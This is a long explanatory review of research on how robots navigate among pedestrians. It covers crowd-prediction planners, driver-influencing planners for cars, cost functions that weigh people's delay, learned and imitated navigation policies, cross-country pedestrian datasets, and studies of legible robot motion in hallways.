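Trautman had poor results with reciprocal velocity obstacles, an earlier form of the same idea. In the cafeteria, a robot using this method sometimes failed to respond to a single person walking straight towards it. He blamed noisy tracking and people not choosing their velocities as the method prescribes. People are no more likely to follow ORCA's rules. SICNav uses ORCA to predict how people will move, but it adds separate constraints on the robot, so a bad prediction does not necessarily lead to a bad manoeuvre.

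### Cars that change what drivers do

A planner that can predict how people will respond to a robot can also choose movements that will produce a particular response. In 2016, Dorsa Sadigh and colleagues published a planner that does this for self-driving cars. They used inverse reinforcement learning to estimate what a human driver values, such as speed and staying in lane, and assumed the driver would pick the best response to whatever the car did. The car then chose its actions based on the predicted responses.

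The planner produced tactics that nobody had programmed. The car merged in front of a driver to make them slow down, blocked two lanes to make a driver move to a third, and backed up slightly at a crossroads so that the other driver would go first. Simulator tests with human drivers suggested that the planner could change their behaviour in the intended ways.

Game theorists call this arrangement a Stackelberg game, in which one player moves first and the other responds. In the hallway example, if the robot visibly commits to the right, the woman must choose between losing one second and losing four. She keeps right, and the robot gets the outcome it prefers. If she committed first, the robot would lose a second instead.

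Samavi and colleagues point out that these driving methods usually deal with one car and one driver, on roads with clear rules. Pedestrian crowds contain many people who also react to each other. Their model still partly shares the Stackelberg assumption, because people in it respond to the robot's plan.

A robot can use the same technique to give a driver the right of way by backing up at the crossroads, or to take it by cutting in and making the driver brake. A better model of people's reactions makes the robot more capable of both, so whether it is considerate depends on what its planner penalizes.

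### Counting on people to yield

A robot that counts on people yielding may learn to make them yield. SICNav shows how this could happen unintentionally. Samavi and colleagues penalize the robot's distance from its goal and the effort of its movements, but not the effects on people, as long as nobody collides. If two plans avoid a collision, the one that is quicker for the robot has the lower cost, even if it is quicker because someone has to step aside.

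The robot's experience can also reinforce the habit. If it drives on and people jump out of the way, its records will contain examples of people moving for robots. If an engineer used those records to improve the model, it would predict with more confidence that people will move, even if the people in the records had moved out of alarm.

The reply is that a robot that doesn't count on people to make room ends up freezing again. In the cafeteria, the robot that only drove forward when it was safe got stuck in the denser crowds. The planner that looked for a path without any help from people did worse, because it ended up against the walls. A robot standing in a lunch queue also forces diners to walk around it. People make room for each other all the time, and a robot that never accepted a few centimetres from anybody would be stranger to meet than one that did.

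Both arguments can be right, because a planner can expect people to cooperate and still treat their effort as a cost. The designer could add a charge for the delay the robot causes:

J = robot's delay + w × person's delay

Suppose the robot can drive straight on, which delays a woman by two seconds, or move aside, which delays the robot by one second and the woman by half a second. If w is the weight the robot gives her delay relative to its own, the weighted delay is 2w for driving on and 1 + 0.5w for moving aside. The robot moves aside when w is above 0.67, so it would do so if her time counted as much as its own. With w at zero, as in SICNav's cost function, it drives on. The robot keeps moving in both cases. To measure her delay, it has to compare her path with the one she would have taken had it not been there, and a forecast that ignores the robot is useful for this.

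### People who cannot or do not step aside

A man looking at his phone may not see the robot, a wheelchair user may have no room to turn, and someone who does see the robot may decide that it should be the one to move. IGP begins by assuming that the man will help make room. Trautman argues that as he keeps walking straight, the evidence should eventually outweigh this assumption, so the forecast changes and the robot goes around him. Trautman reports seeing this in the cafeteria.

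The risk is that the robot finds out too late. Suppose it meets the man head-on in two seconds, and their centres must be 80 centimetres apart when they pass. The robot keeps replanning and always expects him to cover half of the sideways distance that is still missing. If he never moves, the missing distance with t seconds left is

g = 0.8 × √(t / 2) metres

| Time left | Distance still missing | Robot's sideways speed if it expects half | Speed it needs if he does nothing |
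|---|---|---|---|
| 2 s | 0.80 m | 0.20 m/s | 0.40 m/s |
| 1 s | 0.57 m | 0.28 m/s | 0.57 m/s |
| 0.5 s | 0.40 m | 0.40 m/s | 0.80 m/s |
| 0.2 s | 0.25 m | 0.63 m/s | 1.26 m/s |

If the robot can move sideways at no more than 0.5 metres per second, it has to stop relying on him to cooperate at least 1.3 seconds before they meet. Suppose it initially assigns a 90% probability to his cooperating, and a cooperative person has a 50% chance of showing it in any quarter of a second. After three quarters of a second without a sign, the robot would still estimate that cooperation was slightly more likely than not, but only 1.25 seconds would be left, which is too late to move aside.

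Slowing down gives the robot more time. If the robot is moving forward at one metre per second and the man at 1.4, they are three metres apart at that point. If the robot stops moving forward, it has 2.1 seconds left, enough to slide the rest of the way at 0.3 metres per second. A cautious planner would therefore slow the robot down until the man had shown that he was moving over, then speed it up.

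SICNav limits its reliance on people with a hard constraint against collisions, but the constraint applies to a plan in which people react as ORCA predicts. These joint plans are collision-free by construction, as Samavi and colleagues say, but a distracted person may not move as predicted. Replanning ten times a second reduces the danger if the robot can still stop or turn in time.

The model accounts for some people who cannot step aside. It includes walls, so it will not predict that someone beside a wall will step through it. It also has a speed limit for each person, which a designer could lower for somebody with a walking frame. If the limit is zero, the model treats the person as an obstacle that the robot must avoid without their help. But the robot would first have to recognise the walking frame, and it has no comparable way to tell that somebody is deaf, in pain or tired of moving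 aside.

A designer can also vary how much of the collision avoidance the robot expects people to do. If it expects them to do half, it behaves like another pedestrian. Expecting them to do none is sensible near a school or on a hospital ward, but may leave the robot stuck in a crowded lobby. The robot could also start by expecting nothing from each person, and expect more only when they turn towards it or begin to make room. In a narrow corridor, a robot using this last approach would have to wait at a wide spot until the other person had passed.

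## Learning considerate movement from human behaviour

A designer who sets a robot's costs by hand has to choose numbers that people rarely put into words, such as how many metres of detour one unit of discomfort is worth. Chen, Everett and colleagues (2017), in *Socially Aware Motion Planning with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, note that engineers often have to tune the forces in social-force models individually, and that the right values can differ a lot between pedestrians. People walk through crowds without knowing these numbers, so researchers have tried to learn considerate movement from data instead.

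| Method | Input | Training signal | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse reinforcement learning | Recorded paths of people, and a list of features to measure | The gap between the features of the model's paths and those of the recorded paths | Weights for a cost function |
| Reinforcement learning in simulation | A simulated crowd and a reward | The reward each simulated encounter earns | A network that scores possible moves |
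| Imitation | Recordings of robots that people drove | The gap between the network's choice and the driver's | A network that turns sensor data into a path |

### Matching recorded paths

Earlier work by Ziebart and colleagues used inverse reinforcement learning to infer the reward function behind one pedestrian's route at a time. *Socially Compliant Mobile Robot Navigation via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kretzschmar, Spies and colleagues, 2016) applied the method to everyone in an encounter at once. The paper describes a joint path, which contains one path for each person, by travel time, acceleration, speed, closeness to other people and closeness to walls.

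The model is a probability distribution p over joint paths. Its average features have to match those of the recordings, written f_D:

E_p[f(x)] = f_D

Many distributions satisfy this condition. If people pass each other at one metre on average, they might all keep one metre away, or half might keep 50 centimetres and half 1.5 metres. The method picks the distribution with the highest entropy, which assumes nothing beyond the match. It always has the form

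p(x) = exp(−θ · f(x)) / Z

where θ holds one weight for each feature and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. The term θ · f(x) is a cost function like the hand-set ones, but the recordings determine its weights. Training raises a weight when the model's paths have too much of that feature, and lowers it when they have too little.

Suppose people in a lobby can either walk close past a stranger, which has a closeness of 1, or take a detour, which has a closeness of 0 but takes two seconds longer. In the recordings, 80% take the detour, so average closeness is 0.2. Let each second have a weight of 0.5. If the closeness weight starts at 1, both routes have the same weighted total and the model predicts an average closeness of 0.5. This is too high, so training raises the closeness weight to about 2.4, where the model's average is also 0.2. With the same weights, the model would predict that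 60% of people take the detour if it added four seconds instead of two.

A model has to treat passing somebody on the left and passing them on the right separately, because the average of the two paths runs straight into them. Kretzschmar and colleagues therefore give each combination of passing sides its own probability. These probabilities depend on a separate set of features, such as a general preference for one side and whether a path splits up a group. The robot follows its own part of the most probable joint path and replans five times a second.

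The team tested the predictions on two sets of recordings. In one, four people read newspaper articles at different places in a room and, at a signal, all walked to their next article, so they repeatedly had to avoid each other. The other was recorded at a hotel entrance. The model predicted people's movement over the next four seconds more accurately than social forces, reciprocal velocity obstacles and the group's own earlier method. All four methods were given each person's destination, which a robot usually does not have.

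Ten people then watched animations and judged whether each showed real pedestrians or an algorithm. They judged 79% of the real recordings, 68% of the model's paths and 35% of the social forces paths to be human. This is good evidence that the model captures how people walk, but weaker evidence that its paths are considerate, since inconsiderate pedestrians also look human and none of the ten had to walk past a robot.

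Fahad, Chen and Guo, in *Learning How Pedestrians Navigate*, replaced the weighted sum with a neural network trained on pedestrian behaviour in an uncontrolled setting. A neural network can represent preferences that a weighted sum cannot, but what it has learned is harder to inspect. Baghi and Dudek (2021), in *Sample Efficient Social Navigation Using Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, aimed to make the learning more efficient.

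### A passing rule as a penalty

Chen and colleagues doubted that matching features would generalise, because the same person walks differently from one run to the next. It is hard to specify exactly how to turn when passing a pedestrian, but easy to specify that passing on the wrong side is bad. Their method, socially aware CADRL, uses reinforcement learning in a simulation with up to four walkers.

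The basic reward is positive when a walker reaches its goal and negative when it collides or comes within 20 centimetres of others. Later rewards count for less, which favours arriving sooner. A neural network learns to estimate the value of each situation, and the walker picks the velocity with the highest sum of immediate reward and estimated future value. All the walkers use the same network, so each learns to rely on the others to do their share of avoiding collisions.

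Trained on this reward alone, the walkers developed customs of their own. They usually passed oncoming walkers on the right, but they also tended to overtake on the right, which mixes the right-hand and left-hand rules. To teach them a human rule, the team added a second reward:

R_norm = q if the walker is in a position that breaks the rule, and 0 otherwise

Here q is a negative number. For passing on the right, the penalty applies when an oncoming walker is one to four metres ahead and up to two metres to the right, unless the goal is within three metres. Overtaking and crossing have their own zones. The boundaries do not need to be exact. Shrinking the zones by 30% lengthened training from 700 to 1,250 rounds but changed the final behaviour little. Zones that were too large, however, could prevent training from converging.

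The team ran each policy on 200 random encounters. The figures below are for two walkers, and extra time is any time beyond what a straight walk to the goal would take.

| Policy | Preference for passing on the right | Preference for overtaking on the left | Average extra time |
|---|---|---|---|
| ORCA, with no learning | 55% | 50% | 0.46 s |
| Learned, no rule | 90% | 37% | 0.27 s |
| Learned, left-hand rule | 2% | 14% | 0.30 s |
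| Learned, right-hand rule | 98% | 83% | 0.31 s |

The right-hand rule slowed each walker by only 0.04 seconds. With four walkers, the preference for following the rule fell to 88% for passing and 70% for overtaking. The rule is a soft constraint, so the policy can break it when following it would take too long.

Chen and colleagues then tested the right-hand policy on a vehicle driving indoors on a university campus, among students and tourists. It travelled at 1.2 metres per second to ten random goals, on average more than 50 metres apart. About ten people a minute came within two metres of it, and the safety driver walking behind never had to take over. The team reports that the vehicle generally followed the rule, but gives no count of the passes and no comparison with a policy that lacked the rule. The runs are therefore better evidence that the vehicle was safe than that the rule helped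 anyone.

According to *A comparative evaluation of machine learning methods for robot navigation* (2020), a robot using the policy also cannot move backwards, so it could not back out of a hallway too narrow for two to pass.

### Copying drivers

Imitation learning needs neither a list of features nor a reward. A network takes the sensor data recorded while a person drove a robot and learns to choose the path the driver chose. SCAND, the Socially Compliant Navigation Dataset, is a widely used collection of such drives.

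A network trained this way may do worse in unfamiliar places. Marpally, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ACME*, tested ViNT, a navigation network trained on several datasets including SCAND. Its predicted paths ended an average of 46 centimetres from the driver's position in SCAND, but 85 centimetres in the team's new recordings.

Fang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) found in *From Obstacles to Etiquette* that ViNT, on a real robot, often headed straight for its goal, even through a group of people. This may be because drivers go straight most of the time, so the few seconds in which they steer around people talking have little influence on the training.

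### Choosing a path with a vision-language model

Fang and colleagues' own system uses a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input and answers in text. It works in four steps:

1. The robot builds a cost map from its laser readings and a forecast of people's movements over the next 2.4 seconds.
2. An A* search finds routes through various intermediate points, and the system keeps three to six that differ clearly.
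3. The system draws these paths on the camera image. The vision-language model describes each path in a sentence, picks the most polite one and gives a reason.
4. The planner follows whichever of its current paths is closest to that choice, because the scene has changed slightly by the time the answer arrives. A separate controller sets the speed and avoids people.

The team had GPT-4o, a large model from OpenAI, choose a path in 4,851 images from SCAND, then trained a smaller, faster model to give the same kind of answers. The SCAND drivers' routes only set a rough goal. The robot's politeness therefore depends on GPT-4o's judgement, not directly on what the drivers did.

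The team compared the system with five others on a four-legged robot in staged scenes, with three runs of each. In one scene, a person on a ladder wiped a glass wall, and the robot was supposed to stay out of the area where the person might fall. In another, two people talked as they walked, and the robot was not supposed to go between them. The table gives average times in seconds.

| System | Ladder: time to goal | Ladder: time in the fall zone | Talkers: time to goal | Talkers: time between them |
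|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues | 28.5 | 0 | 28.5 | 0 |
| GSON (uses a vision-language model to find groups) | 30.4 | 8.3 | 38.3 | 1.4 |
| VLM-Social-Nav (uses one to score the next move) | 32.2 | 0.7 | Not reached in 90 | 0 |
| ViNT (imitation) | 46.2 | 12.3 | 47.1 | 1.4 |
| AttnGraph-RL (reinforcement learning) | 29.1 | 5.7 | Not reached in 90 | 0 |
| G-MPC (forecasts for groups) | 54.6 | 8.4 | 68.1 | 2.6 |

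The new system was the only one to reach the goal in both scenes without entering either zone. GSON did badly at the ladder because one person is not a group. AttnGraph-RL ran into the ladder.

Much of the improvement seems to come from the paths the vision-language model chooses from. When the planner did not forecast people's movements, 39% of the sampled paths cut through a group, compared with 9% when it forecast them 2.4 seconds ahead. Showing the model whole paths also matters. When the team showed it only the first 1.2 metres of each path, it chose the same direction as VLM-Social-Nav in 33 of 37 cases.

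The test was small, with only three runs per scene, and the team decided in advance which behaviour counted as polite. The results therefore show that the robot did what its designers considered polite, not that the people in the scenes agreed. The model also uses only the current camera image, so it can miss a queue that extends out of view.

### Differences between countries and robot bodies

GPT-4o was asked for conventions that most people follow, with no country named. ACME, a dataset by Marpally and colleagues, allows direct comparison between countries. Eight teams in Singapore, Japan, the United States, Germany and Spain recorded 29 hours of robots that people steered through crowds, and all but the Spanish team also filmed pedestrians from above, for a total of 43.5 hours.

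The clearest difference is the side on which pedestrians pass each other. In Germany and the United States, they strongly preferred the right. In Japan and Singapore, they tended to pass on the left in open areas and wide corridors, but the preference was weaker in narrow corridors. A fixed left-hand rule would therefore be less reliable in narrow corridors, where a robot has less room to correct a mistake.

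Personal space varied less. In open areas, people left about the same distance in front of them at every site, slightly less in Germany and slightly more in the United States. In corridors, they left less space at their sides. The surveys behind proxemics found that preferred distances between strangers differ between countries, but two people walking past each other may not get the distance they prefer.

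The recordings don't show how much of the difference comes from culture and how much from setting. All the German recordings were made outdoors, where people walked fast, while one of the two Japanese sites was a science museum, where people walked slowly and stopped to look at things. The Asian sites were also more crowded, and people in crowds form lanes and follow each other closely whatever the local custom.

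The evidence on how a robot's body matters is also confounded. Operators in Singapore drove a four-legged robot no more than 40 centimetres tall, and operators in Spain drove a robot 1.33 metres tall. Both groups could make their robot say "Attention! Robot here". The small robot's operators used the phrase across a wider range of crowd levels, which fits the idea that people overlook a robot at knee height, but the difference could also come from the places or the operators.

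In Japan, people who walked with suitcase-shaped robots said "Excuse me" themselves, and they spoke much less often than the remote operators made their robots speak. Marpally and colleagues think pedestrians were responding to the person and hardly noticed the suitcase. A network trained on these drives might therefore predict that people will make room for a suitcase travelling alone.

### What people want from a robot

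Pedestrian recordings show how people behave around each other, but people may want robots to behave differently. Someone might let a stranger brush past her in a corridor because she can see that he has noticed her, but be alarmed if a heavy robot passed that close. A model that matched human paths perfectly would still make the robot pass as close as the stranger did. As the lift study in the first section found, people do not always expect robots to follow human conventions.

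Kretzschmar and colleagues accept that copying pedestrians is not always desirable. Their method can also learn from a person driving the robot by remote control. These demonstrations show a robot moving, but the driver still has to guess what bystanders want.

In *Learning Human-Aware Robot Navigation from Physical Interaction via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Kollmitz, Koller and colleagues (2020) had the people a robot was passing push on its force-sensitive shell to show how they wanted it to go by. Inverse reinforcement learning turned the pushes into costs. This is the most direct answer to the objection, because the person who would feel the discomfort supplies the example. However, the method only works within arm's reach, and people in the Toyota hallway cared about what the robot did when it was still eight metres away.

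### Bad manners in the recordings

Recordings of pedestrians include people who cut through conversations, walk in the middle of corridors and look at their phones. A robot that learns from the recordings and always takes the most probable path, as Kretzschmar and colleagues' robot does, will avoid the bad manners of a minority but exaggerate those of a majority. Suppose 30% of recorded walkers cut between two people who are talking, and a model matches that rate. A robot that chose paths at random according to the model's probabilities would interrupt three conversations in ten, while one that always took the most probable path would interrupt none. If the recordings came from a rush hour in which 60% of people cut through, the robot taking the most probable path would interrupt every conversation.

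Scoring a robot by how closely it follows people's recorded paths is flawed because, as Mavrogiannis and colleagues point out, the recorded path may not have been the best one, and several others may have been just as good.

Careful data collection helps to some extent. ACME's operators had to choose a goal before each drive and mark drives to discard, such as those where the robot behaved erratically. This removes failed drives, but not drives that reached the goal by making someone step aside.

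Another answer is to keep the bad behaviour in the dataset and label it as non-compliant. Training can then penalise what those examples have in common instead of copying them. Such labels would be useful because ordinary recordings rarely contain collisions or other serious failures. They also fit Chen and colleagues' view that people can recognise a violation more easily than they can describe good behaviour.

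Labels that describe only the situation don't show whether the robot behaved considerately. ACME's annotators applied the tag for passing a group in conversation 1,854 times, which helps researchers find these encounters, but the tag doesn't indicate whether the robot passed politely. The choice of annotators also matters, because someone watching a video may accept a pass that felt too close to the person in it, and annotators in Bonn and Singapore might disagree about which side the robot should have passed on.

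### Simplified crowds

A robot that learns in simulation doesn't copy people's inconsiderate behaviour, but it does learn from a simplified crowd. Mavrogiannis and colleagues report that crowd simulators assume everyone follows the same rules and knows where all their neighbours are. Real crowds include people who have not seen the robot. In Chen and colleagues' simulation, every walker runs the same policy as the robot, so the robot never practises with anyone who won't cooperate.

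An earlier version of the method was trained with only two walkers at a time. In tests with four, it sometimes came within ten centimetres of somebody because it avoided the nearest walker by heading towards another. Training with four walkers increased the distances it kept from people.

Designers can vary the simulation like this, but only in ways they have thought of. As a further precaution, they can limit what the learned policy controls. Chen and colleagues' vehicle could choose only directions that its sensors showed to be free of obstacles, which protects people and furniture that the simulation left out. This restriction would not stop the vehicle from driving between two friends walking together, and the team left such groups for future work.

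## Movement that shows what the robot intends

A robot that passes people on the correct side may still worry them if they can't tell in time which side it has chosen. *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) explains how a robot's movement can reveal its goal, and why the movement that reveals it most clearly is not always the one people expect.

Legible movement lets an observer infer the robot's goal quickly and confidently. Predictable movement matches what an observer who already knows the goal would expect. In *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, Dragan and Srinivasa (2014) compare the difference to handwriting. People write their diaries in their usual hand, with little effort, but write more carefully when someone else has to read it.

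Legibility and predictability conflict when the same movement could lead to several goals. Suppose two bottles stand close together and a robot arm reaches straight for the one on the right. Someone who knew the goal would expect this path, but someone who didn't would be unable to tell which bottle the arm was reaching for during much of the movement. If the arm bends out to the right, its goal becomes clear sooner, but its path is less predictable. With only one bottle on the table, the straight reach is both predictable and legible.

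### The observer's belief

To plan legible movement, a robot reverses the calculation that predicted whether a man in a lobby was going to the lift or the exit: it works out which destination an observer would infer from its own path. If the robot has gone from its start S to a point Q, the observer's belief in goal G is

P(G | S→Q) = (1/Z) × P(G) × exp(−C(S→Q) − V_G(Q)) / exp(−V_G(S))

C(S→Q) is the cost of the path so far, and V_G is the lowest possible cost of reaching G from the point in brackets. P(G) is the belief before the robot moves, and Z makes the beliefs add up to 1. As before, a bigger detour makes a goal less likely.

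The legibility score averages the belief in the true goal, G*, over a trip of length T in time:

legibility = ∫ P(G* | S→ξ(t)) f(t) dt / ∫ f(t) dt

Here ξ(t) is the robot's position at time t. A common choice for the weight f(t) is T − t, which makes early certainty count most and falls to zero on arrival, when the goal is already obvious.

Suppose a robot starts at (0, 0) and is going to (1, 4), measured in metres, while the other possible goal is (−1, 4). The observer thinks both goals equally likely and discounts paths by exp(−2 × length). On the direct line, the robot passes through (0.25, 1), where it is 3.09 metres from its goal and 3.25 from the other. The other terms are the same for both goals, so only this difference of 0.158 metres matters:

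P = 1 / (1 + exp(−2 × 0.158)) = 0.58

If the robot swings out to (0.8, 1) instead, the distances are 3.01 and 3.50 metres and the belief rises to 0.73. The detour adds only about 0.16 metres to the whole trip.

| Distance forward | Weight | Belief on the direct line | Belief after swinging out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m | 3 | 0.58 | 0.73 |
| 2 m | 2 | 0.71 | 0.81 |
| 3 m | 1 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Weighted average | | 0.67 | 0.79 |

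Dragan and Srinivasa's planner starts with the direct path and adjusts it in small steps to raise the path's legibility score. The optimisation produces exaggerated movements like those that animators use, although nobody programmed the planner to exaggerate. The closer together the goals are, the more exaggeration the robot needs. With three goals in a row, however, the most legible path to the middle one is the direct path, because a swing to either side would suggest a different goal.

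Legibility can also conflict with other aims. In one simulated example, the planner moved the robot closer to an obstacle than an observer would expect because this made the robot's goal clearer. If the obstacle were a person, the robot would be crowding them to make its goal clearer to someone else.

### Tests with video

Dragan and Srinivasa tested the two definitions with 432 people online. The participants watched slowed-down videos of a dot, a two-armed robot called HERB, or a human arm moving toward one of two nearby objects. Some participants first imagined the movement they expected, then rated from 1 to 7 how well the video matched it. Others stopped the video as soon as they thought they knew the goal.

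The predictable movements matched expectations better than the legible ones, by an average of 0.8 points. The legible movements scored 6.75 on a measure that rewarded early, correct guesses, compared with 5.73 for the predictable ones and 2.5 for random guessing. Both effects were statistically significant but small, with the type of movement explaining about 2% of the variation. The HERB videos may have been too similar to show a larger difference, since their calculated legibility scores were 0.67 and 0.63.

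HERB's predictable movement also matched people's expectations no better than its legible one. The team asked five more people how they expected HERB to reach for the object, and each described a different movement. One thought its large hand would have to avoid knocking over the other object, and another expected it to move one joint at a time. The cost function C in the formula did not reflect how these people expected HERB to move.

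Later researchers have tried to learn what observers infer instead of assuming a cost function. *Encoding Predictability and Legibility for Style-Conditioned Diffusion Policy* (2026) describes methods that train a model of the observer on examples, and others that use reinforcement learning to raise a legibility score. It criticises a recent system, Legibility Diffuser, for ignoring how ambiguous the scene is and for needing someone to set the amount of exaggeration by hand.

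### The limit on exaggeration

According to the formula, more exaggeration can keep making a robot's goal clearer even after the path has become absurd. A real observer might start to think the robot was broken or going somewhere else. The table continues the example, and in its last column the observer also considers that the robot may be going to neither goal. That possibility has a fixed weight of 0.1, compared with 1 for a goal that requires no detour.

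| Robot's position | Extra travel | Belief with two possible goals | Belief if "neither" is possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.25, 1) | 0 m | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| (0.8, 1) | 0.16 m | 0.73 | 0.66 |
| (2, 1) | 1.28 m | 0.90 | 0.42 |
| (4, 1) | 4.24 m | 0.96 | Below 0.01 |

When the robot has only two possible goals, the observer becomes almost certain which one it is heading for as its detour doubles the length of the trip. If the observer can also conclude that the robot is heading for neither goal, a modest detour works best.

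Dragan and Srinivasa, in *Generating Legible Motion* (2013), prevented absurd paths by setting a maximum cost, β, which they call a trust region:

maximise legibility(ξ), subject to C(ξ) ≤ β

In the example, a maximum path length of 4.5 metres would stop the robot from swinging out much beyond 1.1 metres, where the two-goal belief is 0.79.

They tested seven versions of a dot's path, one direct and six with the limit β doubling from 10 to 320, and got usable answers from 297 people. Legibility rose until β reached 40, then levelled off. This time β explained about 20% of the variation. Legibility did not fall at high values as expected, perhaps because most people guessed the goal at the start of the most exaggerated path and never judged the middle.

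The team therefore showed the first half of three of the paths to 90 more people. People were most confident in the correct goal at β = 40. At β = 320, they were much more likely to think the dot was heading for neither goal. The best limit for a dot on a screen may not suit a delivery robot, because people watching the robot also have to decide whether to get out of its way.

### Several observers and blocked views

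A swing to the side helps only people who can see it. Yammanuru, Lusardi and colleagues (2026), in *From Legible to Inscrutable Trajectories*, score the path separately for each observer, using only the part that the observer can see. For observers who should understand the robot, the planner maximises

Σₒ Mₒ × legibility(part of the path that observer o can see)

where Mₒ is the importance of observer o. If someone sees none of the path, their score is zero, so the planner tends to keep the robot in people's view for longer. This could conflict with keeping out of their way.

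A path that is clear to one person can be less clear to another. Suppose a man sees only the first metre of the example path, while a woman behind a pillar sees only the third. The swing raises his belief from 0.58 to 0.73 but lowers hers from 0.75 to 0.71. When she sees the robot, it is driving almost straight ahead after its swing, which gives her less evidence of its direction. The formula leaves out what she might infer from where the robot first appeared.

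Taylor, Mamantov and Admoni (2022), in *Observer-Aware Legibility for Social Navigation*, studied a robot waiter in a restaurant. When the robot planned its path for a particular observer's view, people with an incomplete view could identify its goal for more of its journey, but people did less well on paths planned for somebody else. Their guesses depended more on what was in their field of view than on how near they were to the observer for whom the robot had planned. A planner that serves several tables at once therefore needs to account for what each diner can see, including what blocks the view.

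How clearly a movement shows the robot's goal also depends on the observer's angle. Someone watching from the side may barely notice a swing towards them, because it changes the robot's distance more than its position in their view. *SLOT-V* (2022) describes a method that projects the robot's path and the possible goals onto the observer's view before scoring them.

### Lights, gaze and speech

People in a corridor also read each other's gaze and the way they turn their bodies, which many robots cannot imitate. A robot can use other signals instead, such as a light on the side where it will pass. MINERVA used its face and voice to get people to move, whereas a signal of intent shows people where the robot will go so that they can decide what to do.

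The calculation for movement also works for signals, if a designer knows how likely people are to notice and understand them. Suppose the robot in the example stays on the direct line and flashes a right-hand light. An observer who thinks the light is four times as likely if the robot is going right raises their belief that it is going right from 0.58 to 0.85. This is higher than the belief from swinging out, and the robot travels no extra distance. But if only half of the observers notice the light, the average belief is 0.71, about the same as with the swing.

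People also need to know what a light means. When a robot is facing someone, a flashing light on its left could mean "I am turning this way" or "pass me on this side", which require opposite reactions. Speech can remove that ambiguity and reach someone who is looking at a phone, but it also disturbs people who are not in the robot's way. A spoken direction such as "on the left" helps little unless the listener knows whose left the robot means.

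Researchers have applied the mathematics of legible motion to other signals. Dragan and Srinivasa mention its use for pointing gestures and for spoken requests, where the robot must choose words that make its request clear. Yammanuru and colleagues describe a planner that treats people as "noisy sensors", who may miss or misunderstand a signal, and searches for the best combination of explicit signals and movement. This seems better than attaching a light to every robot and assuming that people will understand it.

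### Which intention to show in a hallway

In a hallway, it may be obvious where a robot is going but not which side it will pass on. Goyal and colleagues tested whether it is better for the robot's movement to show its destination or its passing side. In their first study, 45 people walked back and forth in a mock hallway 2 metres wide and 5.8 metres long, putting coloured stickers on an easel at each end. On every crossing, a slim robot drove towards them at about 0.33 metres per second. Each person did five trials of about 80 seconds, each with a different version of the robot's planner.

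The five versions differed in what the planner rewarded:

- No legibility: it considered only safety, obstacles and efficiency.
- Destination: it also rewarded movement that made clear which end of the hallway the robot was going to.
- Fixed side: it signalled a passing side that the team had assigned at random.
- Adaptive side: it signalled the side that the person seemed less likely to take.
- Social Momentum: it reinforced whichever passing side was emerging from both parties' movements.

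People rated the robot's competence and their own discomfort from 1 to 9. The team also measured how early each conflict was resolved, counting back from the moment the person and robot were closest. A conflict counted as resolved once the predicted gap between them rose above 80 centimetres and stayed there.

| Version | Competence | Discomfort | Conflict resolved before closest point | Robot's share of avoidance |
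|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social Momentum | 5.75 | 2.52 | 1.63 s | 23% |
| Adaptive side | 5.66 | 2.30 | 1.16 s | 19% |
| Fixed side | 5.05 | 2.95 | 1.22 s | 18% |
| No legibility | 5.05 | 2.53 | 0.28 s | 14% |
| Destination | 4.62 | 3.09 | 0.08 s | 9% |

People found Social Momentum and the adaptive version significantly more competent than the other three. They also sped up and slowed down less around all three versions that signalled a side than around the version with no legibility. Discomfort was low throughout and differed significantly only between the adaptive version and the fixed-side and destination versions.

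Showing the destination did not help because the direct path down a hallway is already the most legible one. The extra reward favored driving straight, often towards the person. Participants complained that the robot ignored their location and "took the same path I was moving".

People gave similar answers for all five versions when asked whether they could quickly tell where the robot was going. The question may have been a poor test, since the robot always went to the other end of the hallway. The evidence that signalling a side made the robot's intention clearer comes from how people moved. Goyal and colleagues added the measures of conflict resolution and avoidance later, as an exploratory analysis, so the result needs confirmation in a study designed to test it.

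Custom does not seem to explain the improvement. Across all versions, 69% of encounters ended with both parties on the same customary side, but the fixed-side robot went against the custom in about half of its encounters. It still resolved conflicts earlier than the version with no legibility, which let people choose the side and followed the custom more often.

### Distracted pedestrians

Goyal and colleagues represent inattention with a number, λ, which divides the cost in the observer's belief:

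P(G | path) ∝ exp(−C / λ)

As λ grows, the goals look closer to equally likely. The earlier example's discount of twice the path length corresponds to a λ of 0.5. If distraction raises λ to 2, the belief at one metre falls to 0.52 on the direct line and 0.56 after the swing. Legible movement would then add only 4 percentage points, compared with 15 for an attentive observer.

To test the effect of distraction, the team had another 45 people do the sticker task while listening to a recorded passage through earbuds and answering questions about it on a phone. They met three versions of the robot: Social Momentum, adaptive side and no legibility. Distraction slowed average walking speed from 1.11 to 0.96 metres per second and roughly doubled reported mental effort.

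Distracted people's ratings did not differ significantly between the three versions, but their movement did. They sped up and slowed down less around Social Momentum than around the version with no legibility. With Social Momentum, conflicts were resolved 2.35 seconds before the closest point, compared with 1.78 seconds for the adaptive version and 0.81 seconds for the version with no legibility.

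The paper's statistical tests found no evidence that distraction changed the effect of any version on any measure, although its title says distraction modulates the effects of legible motion. The ratings differed significantly in the first study but not in the second, which is not enough to show that distraction was the cause. Participants in both studies were also young, with average ages of 22 and 24, and met one robot at a time in a laboratory.

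Goyal and colleagues suggest that distracted people may respond to movement at the edge of their vision without thinking about what it means. A simpler possible explanation is that Social Momentum moved aside earliest and furthest, which left people a clear path whether or not they noticed its signal.

### Help or information

In a 2015 experiment, Dragan, Bauman and colleagues tested whether people get more done when they know the robot's goal sooner (*Effects of Robot Motion on Human-Robot Collaboration*). Eighteen people prepared tea orders with a robot arm. The robot reached for a coloured cup, and the person had to work out which one so they could fetch the matching ingredients. When two cups stood close together, people identified the right one 33% faster with legible movement than with predictable movement.

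The whole order did not take significantly less time, because some people guessed correctly and then hesitated, looking back to check. Twelve of the 18 preferred the legible version, but they felt about equally safe with both. *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (2025) cites other studies in which legible movement did improve perceived safety, comfort or trust.

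The tea task gave people a reason to care about the robot's goal, but a bystander in a hallway usually wants only to get past. The fixed-side robot is therefore the best test of whether information alone helps, because it signalled a side clearly without considering which one the person wanted. People walked more smoothly around it than around the robot with no legibility, so the information helped them, but they rated it no more competent or comfortable. They rated the two versions that also adapted to them as more competent. One participant said the fixed-side robot "didn't adapt to my walking style".

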